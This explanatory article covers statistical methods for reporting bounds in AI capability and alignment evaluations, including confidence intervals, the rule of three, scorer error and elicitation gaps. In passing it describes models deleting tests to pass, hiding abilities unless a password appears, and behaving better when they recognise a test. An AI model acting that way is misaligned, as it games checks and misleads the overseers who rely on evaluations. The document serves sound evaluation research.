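# Reporting Bounds Instead of Single Scores in AI Dangerous-Capability and Alignment Evaluations

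## What a single evaluation score leaves out

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks for a model and a rule for scoring what the model does. Developers, government institutes and independent testers usually publish the outcome as one number, either the share of tasks the model completed or the share of runs in which it misbehaved. Reporting bounds means publishing a lower and an upper limit instead, along with the assumptions behind each.

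Companies use evaluation results to decide when a model needs more safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A key part of such frameworks is the if-then commitment, in which a company agrees to add specified safeguards if tests show that a model can, for example, give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. An inaccurate score can therefore lead a company to leave out safeguards the model needs or add ones it doesn't.

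### Can it, and will it

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) sorts these tests into two kinds. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network or deceiving a person. Alignment evaluations test whether the model has a propensity to use its capabilities for harm. A dangerous-capability result does not establish whether the model would use that capability to do harm.

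To test capability, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses cyber ranges, which it describes as controlled, simulated networks that mimic real systems. An AI agent, a model that uses tools and works through many steps on its own, gets a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. One range simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. An alignment evaluation can be an ordinary programming task. The tester asks the model to repair a program until it passes all its automatic checks, makes the repair very hard, and counts how often the model instead deletes the checks, which it is clearly able to do.

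Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if it were misused or misaligned. So when a capability test finds such capabilities, much of the case for releasing the model has to rest on the alignment tests.

### The vocabulary of bounds

In 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. These success rates, 60% and 30%, are point estimates. A point estimate is a single best guess of an unknown quantity, here the probability that the model completes the range on any one attempt. Ten more attempts at Cooling Tower could easily produce two or four successes.

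A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates one for an old disclosure about Anthropic's Claude 2, which gave a response judged harmful on 4 of 328 test prompts. The point estimate is 1.2%, and the 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, so the upper bound is more than nine times the lower bound.

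Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which the interval a procedure produces contains the true value. A procedure advertised as having 95% coverage can have less. Checking this requires a separate way to determine the true value. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) checks upper limits by repeating a study many times, estimating the true risk each time from a separate test sample, and counting how often that risk is at or below the reported limit. It also measures how far the limit is above the true risk. This second measure is useful because an upper limit of 100% would always cover the true risk but give no information about it.

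Safety questions mostly concern one side of the range, because few people mind if a model misbehaves less often than its developer reported. A one-sided bound is a single upper or lower limit. If the study were repeated many times, the true value would lie beyond the calculated limit in at most a stated share of the repeats.

A certified bound comes with a proof that it holds at a stated confidence if listed assumptions are true. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) asks how many failed attempts an evaluator must see before certifying that an agent is unlikely to complete a dangerous multi-step task. Its rules limit the probability of wrongly certifying an unsafe agent to a small chosen value, and they allow an evaluator to return "unresolved" for a safe agent when there is too little evidence. The proof also assumes that the agent's success rates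 in use are no higher than those measured in tests, and the paper states that the audit does not test this assumption.

### What the 95% refers to

In a result reported as "0.33% to 3.09%, 95% confidence", the 95% describes the method used to calculate the interval. Across very many studies, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value if every assumption behind them, including random selection, were correct. Most people will wrongly conclude that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying in this particular range. As Greenland and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, the interval either contains the true value or does not. Anyone who wants a probability for this range must add a prior distribution, which is an assumption about which values were plausible before the data came in. The result is called a Bayesian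 credible interval.

The same guide corrects two more misreadings. Even under ideal conditions, a 95% interval has only an 83% chance of containing the estimate from a second study of equal precision, so it should not be read as a forecast of the next result. Values outside the interval fit the data poorly under the assumptions used to compute it, but the data do not refute them, because those assumptions may be wrong.

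Trained readers also misinterpret statistical results. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including clinicians, researchers and statisticians, and found misunderstandings in every group. Showing people intervals instead of p-values reduced some errors, but error rates stayed high. If an evaluator reports an interval without explaining it, many readers will probably misinterpret it.

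### Fifty failures

Suppose a tester gives a model 50 dangerous tasks, one attempt at each, and the model fails them all. The published score is 0%. Readers could come away believing any of these:

- The model's chance of success on tasks like these is zero.
- It could not do any of the 50, however often it tried.
- It got nowhere on them.
- It was trying.
- Nobody else could get it to succeed.
- It would refuse to do such things for a user.
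- It is less dangerous than a model that scored 2%.
- Its next version will fail too.

None of these beliefs follows from the score. The tester observed one version of one model, in one set-up, making 50 attempts that one scoring rule marked as failures. Under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that completes 31 steps of a 32-step attack gets the same mark as an agent that never starts. The failures also aren't evidence that the model is unwilling, because a willing model may not be good enough to succeed. The rival that scored 2% succeeded once, and a model with a true success rate of 2% would score 0% in more than a third of 50-attempt tests. The belief about the next version has already proved wrong in practice. Cooling Tower was unsolved until AISI tried the newer Mythos Preview, a later version of a model it had already tested.

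### Four ways to miss the truth

Some of the remaining error comes from running too few trials. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 has a 70% chance of failing a single attempt, and one with a true success rate of 5% has about a 1 in 13 chance of failing every task in a 50-task test. A standard confidence interval measures this error, but the tester still has to decide what the score is meant to estimate. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a test's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. The second needs a wider interval because the test could have contained other questions, so two models can differ clearly on the fixed set but not across the population. For dangerous tasks, accuracy across the population is usually what matters, because an attacker isn't limited to the tasks in the test.

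Scoring is a separate problem because a judge, often another language model, has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) cites findings that a score can change when testers swap the judge but keep the same answers, and that judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own. Scoring errors can make the result too low or too high. A judge can overlook a working attack, and a model can get credit it did not earn by looking up the answers online or finding a solution file left in the test environment. Running more trials does not correct these errors, because a judge that misses half of all successes in 50 tasks will still miss half of them in 5,000.

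A single score also leaves out how much effort the tester put into elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget and training used to get a model's best performance on a task. Weak elicitation can produce a score far below what the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, exploited 5% of a common type of memory flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. No reasonable interval around the 5% would have come near 71%. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models, performance kept rising with the computing budget and showed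 no plateau, so a score on those scenarios means little unless the budget is reported with it.

Finally, test conditions may differ from conditions in use. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) finds that changing only the format of a test can shift measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that developers who test before release implicitly assume that results on test data cap the risk in deployment. This assumption fails if a model's bad behavior depends on some feature that is rare in the tests but common in use. Kaur's argument for the same point doesn't depend on how models actually behave. All of a model's failures could lie among inputs that testers almost never try but users send constantly, so zero failures in testing put no upper limit on the failure rate in use without an assumption linking the two. Such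 an assumption could fail if, for example, a model recognizes a test and behaves better during it.

A standard confidence interval accounts only for the error that comes from running a limited number of trials. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) is unusually clear that its 95% intervals reflect variation across prompts or test items, but not noise in the judge's labels or variation between training runs. This omission becomes more misleading as the test grows. Running 5,000 tasks instead of 50 makes the interval much narrower, but if the judge is poor or the elicitation weak, it narrows around the wrong value.

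Official guidance covers each part of the problem but doesn't fully connect the parts. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that testers report standard errors or intervals. It also recommends that they check automated judges against human ones, experiment with elicitation, match test conditions to real use where practical, and disclose signs that a model recognized it was being tested. But it excludes the interpretation of results from its scope and gives no rule for widening an interval when one of those checks reveals a problem.

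### Why direction matters

Barnett and Thiergart write that when a model completes a dangerous task, the success "conclusively establishes the presence of those capabilities". It supports a lower bound on what the model can do, provided the success is genuine and not, for example, a scoring error. The bound holds even if the model later fails or elicitation was weak, since weak elicitation could only have hidden further capabilities.

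A claim of safety needs an upper bound, either on what the model can do or on its misbehavior rate, which is the probability that it acts in a specified undesired way on an input drawn from a stated distribution. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes this as the reverse of ordinary AI research, which aims to demonstrate what a system can do, whereas alignment research must provide evidence that hazardous behavior is absent even when someone tries to elicit it. Weak elicitation undermines this evidence, since every capability the tester fails to bring out makes the model look safer.

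Mahran argues that behavior alone cannot, even in principle, put an upper bound on a model's capability. A model that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can ignore them and answer as a weaker model would. A weaker model cannot do the reverse, because it cannot respond differently to two inputs that look identical to it. Passing a test therefore establishes only a lower bound, and anyone who argues from behavior alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model cooperated. Mahran's theorem covers exact imitation by idealized agents. Real models that hide abilities may do it imperfectly, and Mahran discusses published work that exposed some of them by adding noise to their internal weights, but the burden of proof still falls on anyone who claims that a model lacks an ability.

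In a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, Google DeepMind argued that a model lacked the situational awareness and stealth needed for scheming (covertly working against its developers). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the argument relied almost exclusively on behavioral tests and gave no reason to think such tests were enough. Traditional safety engineering would have combined them with other evidence, such as formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment.

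Evaluations can support somewhat stronger conclusions about misbehavior than about capability, though the sources disagree on this. Random sampling can put an upper bound on the rate of misbehavior on the distribution sampled. It can't do the same for capability, because nobody can draw a random sample of all the ways to get the best out of a model. Barnett and Thiergart say that honeypots, which are staged opportunities to do harm while apparently unobserved, can demonstrate misalignment but never give robust evidence of alignment. This is a fair warning about models that recognize the staging, but it goes too far if applied to every test in which no failure occurred.

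A test with no failures is weaker evidence when the failure is rarer. In one of Kaur's worked cases, a tester runs 520 prompts to decide whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. If the model never fails, the odds shift toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14, because a model with a 1% rate would have failed about five times on average. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

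## Computing an interval from pass-or-fail results

A pass-or-fail test produces two counts, the number of runs n and the number of failures k, where a failure is a run in which the model misbehaved. To compute an interval for the true failure rate p from these counts, a tester has to assume that every run fails with the same probability and that no run's outcome affects another's. The same formulas apply to a dangerous-capability test, with k counting the runs in which the model succeeded at the dangerous task.

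Most textbooks teach the normal-approximation interval. It takes the observed rate k/n and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

k/n ± 1.96 × √( (k/n)(1 − k/n) / n )

The square root in this formula is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of its center. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent runs approximately follows that curve.

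Suppose a model misbehaves in 3 of 50 runs. The observed rate is 6%, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, and the interval runs from −0.6% to 12.6%. But the true rate can't be negative, or even zero, because the model failed three times. The formula goes wrong because it uses a symmetric bell curve, while the distribution of possible counts is skewed when failures are few, with more room above three than below it. If the model had no failures in 50 runs, the standard error would be zero and the interval would run from 0% to 0%, as if 50 runs could prove that the model never misbehaves.

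### Replacements for the textbook formula

The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but works out the standard error differently. For each candidate value of p, it uses the standard error that p itself would imply, and it keeps the candidate if the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two limits gives:

( k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √( k(n − k)/n + 0.96 ) ) / ( n + 3.84 )

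The Agresti–Coull interval gives nearly the same answer with a simpler calculation. The tester adds two imaginary failures and two imaginary passes to the data, then applies the textbook formula.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. If a test produces k failures, the upper limit is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 2.5%, and the lower limit is the failure rate at which the probability of k or more failures is 2.5%.

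A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution. If the prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, updating it on the results gives a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

| Method | 3 failures in 50 | 0 failures in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.6% to 12.6% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 2.1% to 16.2% | 0% to 7.1% |
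| Agresti–Coull | 1.5% to 17.0% | −1.3% to 8.7% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.3% to 16.5% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 2.2% to 16.2% | 0.05% to 7.0% |

For 3 failures in 50, the four replacements give an upper limit between 16% and 17%, about four percentage points above the textbook formula's. A developer who used the textbook formula would understate the highest plausible failure rate by about a quarter.

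Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 true success rates at random, simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and computed intervals for all 80,000 tests. On small tests, the coverage of normal-approximation intervals was well below the stated level. Even at 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed data many times to estimate how much the average varies, also had coverage below the stated level. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had coverage close to the stated level at every size.

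The simulation somewhat favored the Bayesian method because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated it with true rates from other distributions, the Bayesian method's coverage generally stayed at or above that of the normal approximation.

Miller (2024) makes the main case for simple error bars in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommending the central-limit standard error for any evaluation with a large number of questions and calling bootstrapping unnecessary in ordinary cases. Bowyer and colleagues, writing later, accept that the method works on benchmarks with thousands of questions, but add that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough and that the better intervals take no more effort to compute.

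For rare failures, even several hundred runs can be too few. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, computed exact coverage for a true rate of 0.5%. The textbook 95% interval covers that rate 94.5% of the time with 591 runs and 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one failure, which make up about 15% of tests at this rate. One failure in 591 runs gives an upper limit of 0.5006%, just above the true rate, but one failure in 592 gives 0.4997%, just below it, so the interval misses. Coverage therefore depends more on the expected number of failures than on the number of runs. Even requiring at least five expected failures, a common textbook safeguard, allows coverage to fall to about 87%.

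Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a different prior for 40 runs or fewer, and Agresti–Coull for more than 40. They call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless the user requires coverage of at least the stated level. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds that Clopper–Pearson's extra width is modest and describes any of the alternatives as reasonable.

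It makes sense to insist on the stated confidence level for a published safety bound. The Wilson interval's worst coverage, about 84%, occurs when the true rate is close to zero, and the misses there are harmless for safety because the lower limit is too high. But after a clean result, the Wilson formula gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 2.7/n, which is too low to guarantee 95% coverage. Clopper–Pearson gives about 3/n, which is enough.

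### No failures in n runs

If the true failure rate is p, one run passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% one-sided upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for more than about 30 runs the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval allows only 2.5% for error at the upper end, so its upper limit is about 3.7/n. For 50 clean runs the one-sided bound is 5.8% and the two-sided limit is 7.1%, so a report should state which it used.

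Kaur applies the one-sided bound to public safety benchmarks. If a model gave no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers would be 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If it gave none to 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest test set in Kaur's review, the bound would be 0.14%, or about 1 in 701. Halving the bound takes about twice as many runs without a harmful answer.

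The rule comes from medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, drew it to the attention of surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero for keyhole operations. None of the published series Eypasch examined had a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series.

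Engineers have faced the same arithmetic at much lower failure rates. If a system may fail only once in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing could not establish reliability at the levels such software needs. They also found that models that extrapolate from a program's improving failure record still required excessive testing. Kalra and Paddock found in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would need millions, if not billions, of test miles to demonstrate their reliability on injuries and deaths. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so showing that a driverless car is no worse would take about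 300 million miles without a death. Both papers concluded that safety claims at such rates need something besides ordinary testing, and the same applies to AI failures that occur once in millions of uses.

A Bayesian can avoid some of this by starting from a prior that already favors low rates. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for doing so, partly because supposedly neutral priors give different results when there are no failures. After 30 clean runs, the uniform prior gives an upper limit of 11.2%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, gives 8.0%, and its average estimate of the rate is about half the uniform prior's. Winkler and colleagues recommend being candid about what is already known rather than being conservative. This is good advice for someone making their own decision, but it works less well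 for a developer trying to convince a regulator, because much of the safety claim would then depend on a prior the developer chose.

### Related prompts and repeated samples

Test prompts are rarely independent. Authors often write a few templates and reword each one many times, and a model that refuses one request for a phishing email will probably refuse nine rewordings of it. The standard correction is the design effect, the factor by which this similarity increases the variance of the observed rate:

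design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. ρ is 0 if the results for rewordings are no more alike than those for any other prompts, and 1 if all members of a family give the same result. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With families of 10 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts contain about as much information as 274 independent ones. With families of 25 and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 70% smaller than the number of prompts.

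Miller measured the effect on real results from Anthropic models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The standard error became 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which translates the same math problems into several languages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. Because the correction varies this much between tests, its size has to be estimated from data.

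A test with no failures cannot show whether failures would have come in groups, so the correlation has to come from an earlier test with some failures or from a cautious assumption. Suppose 520 prompts with no failures are made up of 52 families of 10. If the prompts are independent, the upper bound is 0.57%. If the prompts in each family always pass or fail together, the test has only 52 independent observations and the bound is 5.6%. With a correlation of 0.1, the bound is about 0.8% under the beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from family to family. Putting the effective sample size of 274 into the rule of three gives 1.1%, but the effective sample size is only a rough guide here. Kaur recommends reporting both the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound on the actual counts and a bound from a model of the dependence.

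Miller's correction also needs a reasonable number of families. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals with clustered standard errors still contained the true value too rarely on small tests. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each family of questions had the right coverage at all test sizes.

Asking the same prompt several times raises a similar problem. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the model's answers. Extra answers to the same questions reduce only the second part. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and six cut it by five-ninths, but the reduction can never exceed two-thirds. Miller therefore advises averaging the answers to each question before computing the standard error across questions.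 A tester who asks 100 prompts 50 times each, sees no failures, and enters n = 5,000 into the rule of three gets an upper bound of 0.06% on the failure rate. That bound can be right for those 100 prompts, but it is far too low for the wider population of prompts if a few prompts in that population reliably trigger the failure.

Testers can also reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, but Miller warns against this because it changes the behavior under test. A model that gives a harmful one-word answer 10% of the time at its normal setting will never give it at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely word.

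The Claude 2 disclosure, with 4 harmful results on 328 prompts, shows why a report has to state its unit of analysis. Kaur notes that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, but counted prompts in the numerator. The interval of 0.33% to 3.09% therefore applies to prompts, not responses. Anthropic did not publish the number of harmful responses. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, there could have been from 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2%, before allowing for sampling error. According to the model card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples, so failures did cluster by prompt. The response-level rate is closer to what someone asking once would experience, while the prompt-level rate is closer for an attacker with five tries.

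In expert red-teaming, where people search for ways to make a model misbehave, a single trial is even larger. If an expert sends 100 messages, each shaped by the reply to the last, Kaur counts them all as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or a new random seed, with nothing carried over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse this kind of statistics in their own favor by counting each message as a trial.

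### Errors by the scorer

So far every failure has counted as a failure and every pass as a pass. Real scorers make mistakes in both directions. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the scorer flags, and specificity is the share of harmless runs that it leaves alone. The expected share of flagged runs is then:

flag rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the corrected estimate:

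p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an automated judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.995 flags 12 of 1,000 runs. The raw rate is 1.2%, and the corrected rate is (0.012 − 0.005) / 0.795, or about 0.9%. On these figures, about seven of the flags are real failures, five are false alarms, and the judge missed roughly two more failures.

The correction makes the interval wider relative to the estimate. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 12 flags in 1,000 runs is 0.62% to 2.09%, and applying the formula to both ends gives 0.15% to 2.0%. This still treats the judge's accuracy as known exactly, when the tester would more realistically have estimated it by having people check a sample of the judge's decisions. If the judge caught 80 of 100 known failures and wrongly flagged 5 of 1,000 harmless runs, the 95% intervals would be about 71% to 87%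 for its sensitivity and 0.16% to 1.16% for its false-alarm rate. At the top of that second range, false alarms alone would account for nearly all 12 flags. Combining the least favorable ends of all three intervals gives a failure rate between 0% and 2.7%. Each interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true value, so the combined range has guaranteed coverage of only 85%, though its actual coverage will usually be higher. Guaranteeing 95% would require three intervals of about 98.3% each.

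False alarms matter most when failures are rare. In *The First Positive*, Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) analyze a medical test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. One false alarm per 13,000 healthy people lowers the share of positive results that are correct from 100% to 4.9%. Also lowering the test's sensitivity from 100% to 90% only reduces that share to 4.5%. For an AI test with a dozen flags, the easiest remedy is for people to read all the flagged runs, which removes most false alarms but doesn't catch failures the judge overlooked.

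After a clean result, the judge's sensitivity matters and its false-alarm rate does not, because no flags means no false alarms. The tester divides the upper bound by the sensitivity. If a judge with 80% sensitivity flags none of 520 runs, the adjusted upper bound is 0.57% / 0.8, or 0.72%. If nobody has measured the judge's sensitivity, the clean result provides no upper bound, because a judge that never flags anything would have produced it too.

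### Repeated looks and many tests

A 95% interval has its stated coverage only if the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. Testers often check results as they come in and stop when they like what they see, but each check is another chance for an interval to miss the true value. For normally distributed data, five evenly spaced checks raise the chance that at least one of the 95% intervals misses from 5% to about 14%, and twenty checks raise it to about 25%. A tester who stops as soon as the upper limit falls below a safety threshold is stopping when the interval is most likely to be too low.

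A run of trials with no failures from the first trial onward is an exception. The rule-of-three bound can fall below the true rate only if the run lasts long enough, and the chance of that is at most 5% however often the tester looks. This no longer holds if the tester restarts the count after a failure. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1% and the tester wants 299 passes in a row, enough to put the bound at 1%. A single batch of 299 trials has about a 5% chance of containing no failures, but over ten fresh batches, the chance that at least one contains none is about 40%. Restarting is reasonable if the developer has changed the model, but if the change was a response to the failed prompts, those prompts are no longer a fair sample.

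A confidence sequence solves the problem of repeated looks. It is a series of intervals, one after each run, built so that there is a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The tester can then check the results at any time and stop for any reason.

One way to build a sequence uses imaginary bets. For each candidate rate p, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each run at odds that would be fair if p were the true rate. If p is the true rate, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. So the tester rules out any p whose gambler reaches 20 dollars, and the remaining rates form the interval.

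This freedom makes the interval wider. If the gambler spreads the first dollar evenly over all possible rates, 3 failures in 50 runs give an interval of 0.4% to 23%, compared with 1.3% to 16.5% for Clopper–Pearson. With no failures in 520 runs, the upper bound is 1.8% instead of 0.57%. A gambler who expects few failures can lower that bound to 0.71% by placing half the dollar on a rate of exactly zero and spreading the rest evenly. The sequence remains valid if a failure turns up later.

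Choosing among many tests requires a different correction. If a developer runs 20 independent tests and computes a 95% interval for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one interval misses the true value. A developer who publishes only the best-looking results is likely to publish some of the misses. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among all the tests, including unpublished ones. With 20 tests, each bound is allowed an error of 0.25% instead of 5%, and the rule of three becomes a rule of six. No failures in 520 runs then gives an upper bound of 1.15% on the failure rate. Readers can apply this correction only if they know how many tests there were, which is one reason for testers to register their plans in advance.

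### How much a clean result should change one's mind

An upper bound gives the highest failure rate that fits the data reasonably well. It doesn't tell a reader how much safer to consider the model after the test. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the result under two hypotheses. If the model fails either at a worrying rate p₁ or at an acceptable rate p₀, the ratio for n clean runs is:

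( (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) )^n

A ratio of 1/10 means the clean result was ten times as likely from the acceptable model as from the worrying one, so it shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of ten. Kaur mostly sets the acceptable rate at half the worrying one. A tenfold shift then takes 458 clean runs if the worrying rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1%, and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. The shift needed depends on how harmful it would be to release an unsafe model compared with delaying a safe one.

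The same measure shows when a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. In a test of 520 prompts, the two are equally strong when the worrying rate is about 0.13%. Below that rate, the failure is stronger. At 0.01%, for example, either model would probably produce a clean result, so that result shifts the odds by only about 3%, whereas one failure nearly doubles the odds that the model is the worse one. At 1%, the clean result is stronger. A model with that rate would be expected to fail about five times, so even a single failure would favor the safer hypothesis.

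Showing that one model is safer than another takes far more data than putting a bound on one model. Kaur calculates that a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a harmful response. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% rate. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analyzing the difference on each one, which reduces noise because the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

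Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to red-teaming by replacing the two harm rates with the rates at which a procedure elicits harm from a dangerous model and from an acceptable one. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of nine. That is about as much as 4,400 clean prompts in a fixed benchmark where the harm rate is 0.1% for a dangerous model and 0.05% for an acceptable one. If the campaign instead succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns shift the odds by a factor of less than eight. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a test informative. The rates in these examples are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of any real procedure.

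To measure the first rate, an evaluator needs a positive control, a model known to have the capability or fault. If the procedure rarely finds the problem in the control, failing to find it in a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The control also has to resemble the model under test. If the new model recognizes the test and hides its behavior while the control does not, the procedure will look more reliable than it is. The second rate, how often the procedure succeeds against an acceptable model, is harder to measure because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable.

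Kaur's reporting template collects what a reader would need to weigh a clean result, for each model and each category of harm:

- what counts as one trial, with exact numbers of trials, failures and responses per prompt
- the correlation within prompt families, with upper bounds both before and after allowing for it
- how often the procedure finds the problem in the positive control and in an acceptable model, and the resulting likelihood ratio
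- how different the test prompts are from real use, and whether results hold up under rewording and new kinds of attack
- the strongest claim the test can support, and whether the harm may be too rare for any affordable number of clean runs to rule out

A developer already has most of these figures or could get them from its existing results. The rates on the two reference models usually require extra work, and they have the most effect on how much evidence a clean result provides.

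Kaur says that the mathematics is elementary and that its core dates from 1983. The harm rates in the calculations are assumptions, since developers have published few real ones. Kaur argues that the broad pattern holds for any plausible choice of rates, with current benchmarks large enough for harms near 1% and much too small for harms near 0.01%. The likelihood ratio also depends on which two rates the evaluator compares. With 520 clean runs and a worrying rate of 0.1%, the odds shift by a factor of 1.3 if the alternative is a rate of 0.05%, and by a factor of 1.7 if the alternative is a model that never fails. An evaluator could pick the more flattering comparison after seeing the result, so the two rates belong in the test plan.

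## Why a capability score is a lower bound

A capability score is roughly a lower bound, because changing the set-up can often get a higher score from the same model. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluation obtained and the best performance anyone could obtain from the model. Nobody can observe that best performance directly, so researchers estimate part of the gap by comparing weaker set-ups with stronger ones.

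### How the same model gets a higher score

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a small program and retrieve a secret string. If the tester describes the program and asks for an attack in a single message, the model may find the flaw and still fail because its attack code contains a mistake and it can't run the code. With a command line, it can run the attack, read the error message and fix the mistake.

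Prompts and scaffolding affect how the model works on a task. A prompt can instruct the model to list several possible flaws before choosing one. A scaffold can summarize earlier steps when a session grows longer than the model can read at once. A larger budget, usually counted in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), lets the model drop a wrong idea and try another, and a new attempt lets it start again without the wrong idea.

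None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Fine-tuning does change them, but a small amount can bring out abilities the model already had. Mahran describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability without the password. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do the same.

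### Ten attempts at a 10% task

If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. The probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − 0.1)^10 = 0.65

The average score per attempt is still 10%, but an attacker who needs to get in only once has a 65% chance.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that every task is equally hard for the model. In practice, a 10% average often combines tasks the model can sometimes do with tasks it can never do, so attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Here are four sets of tasks with the same single-attempt score:

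| Success rates behind the 10% average | Solved within 10 attempts | Solved within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 65% | 99.5% |
| 20% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 45% | 50% |
| 50% on a fifth of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% |
| 100% on a tenth of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% |

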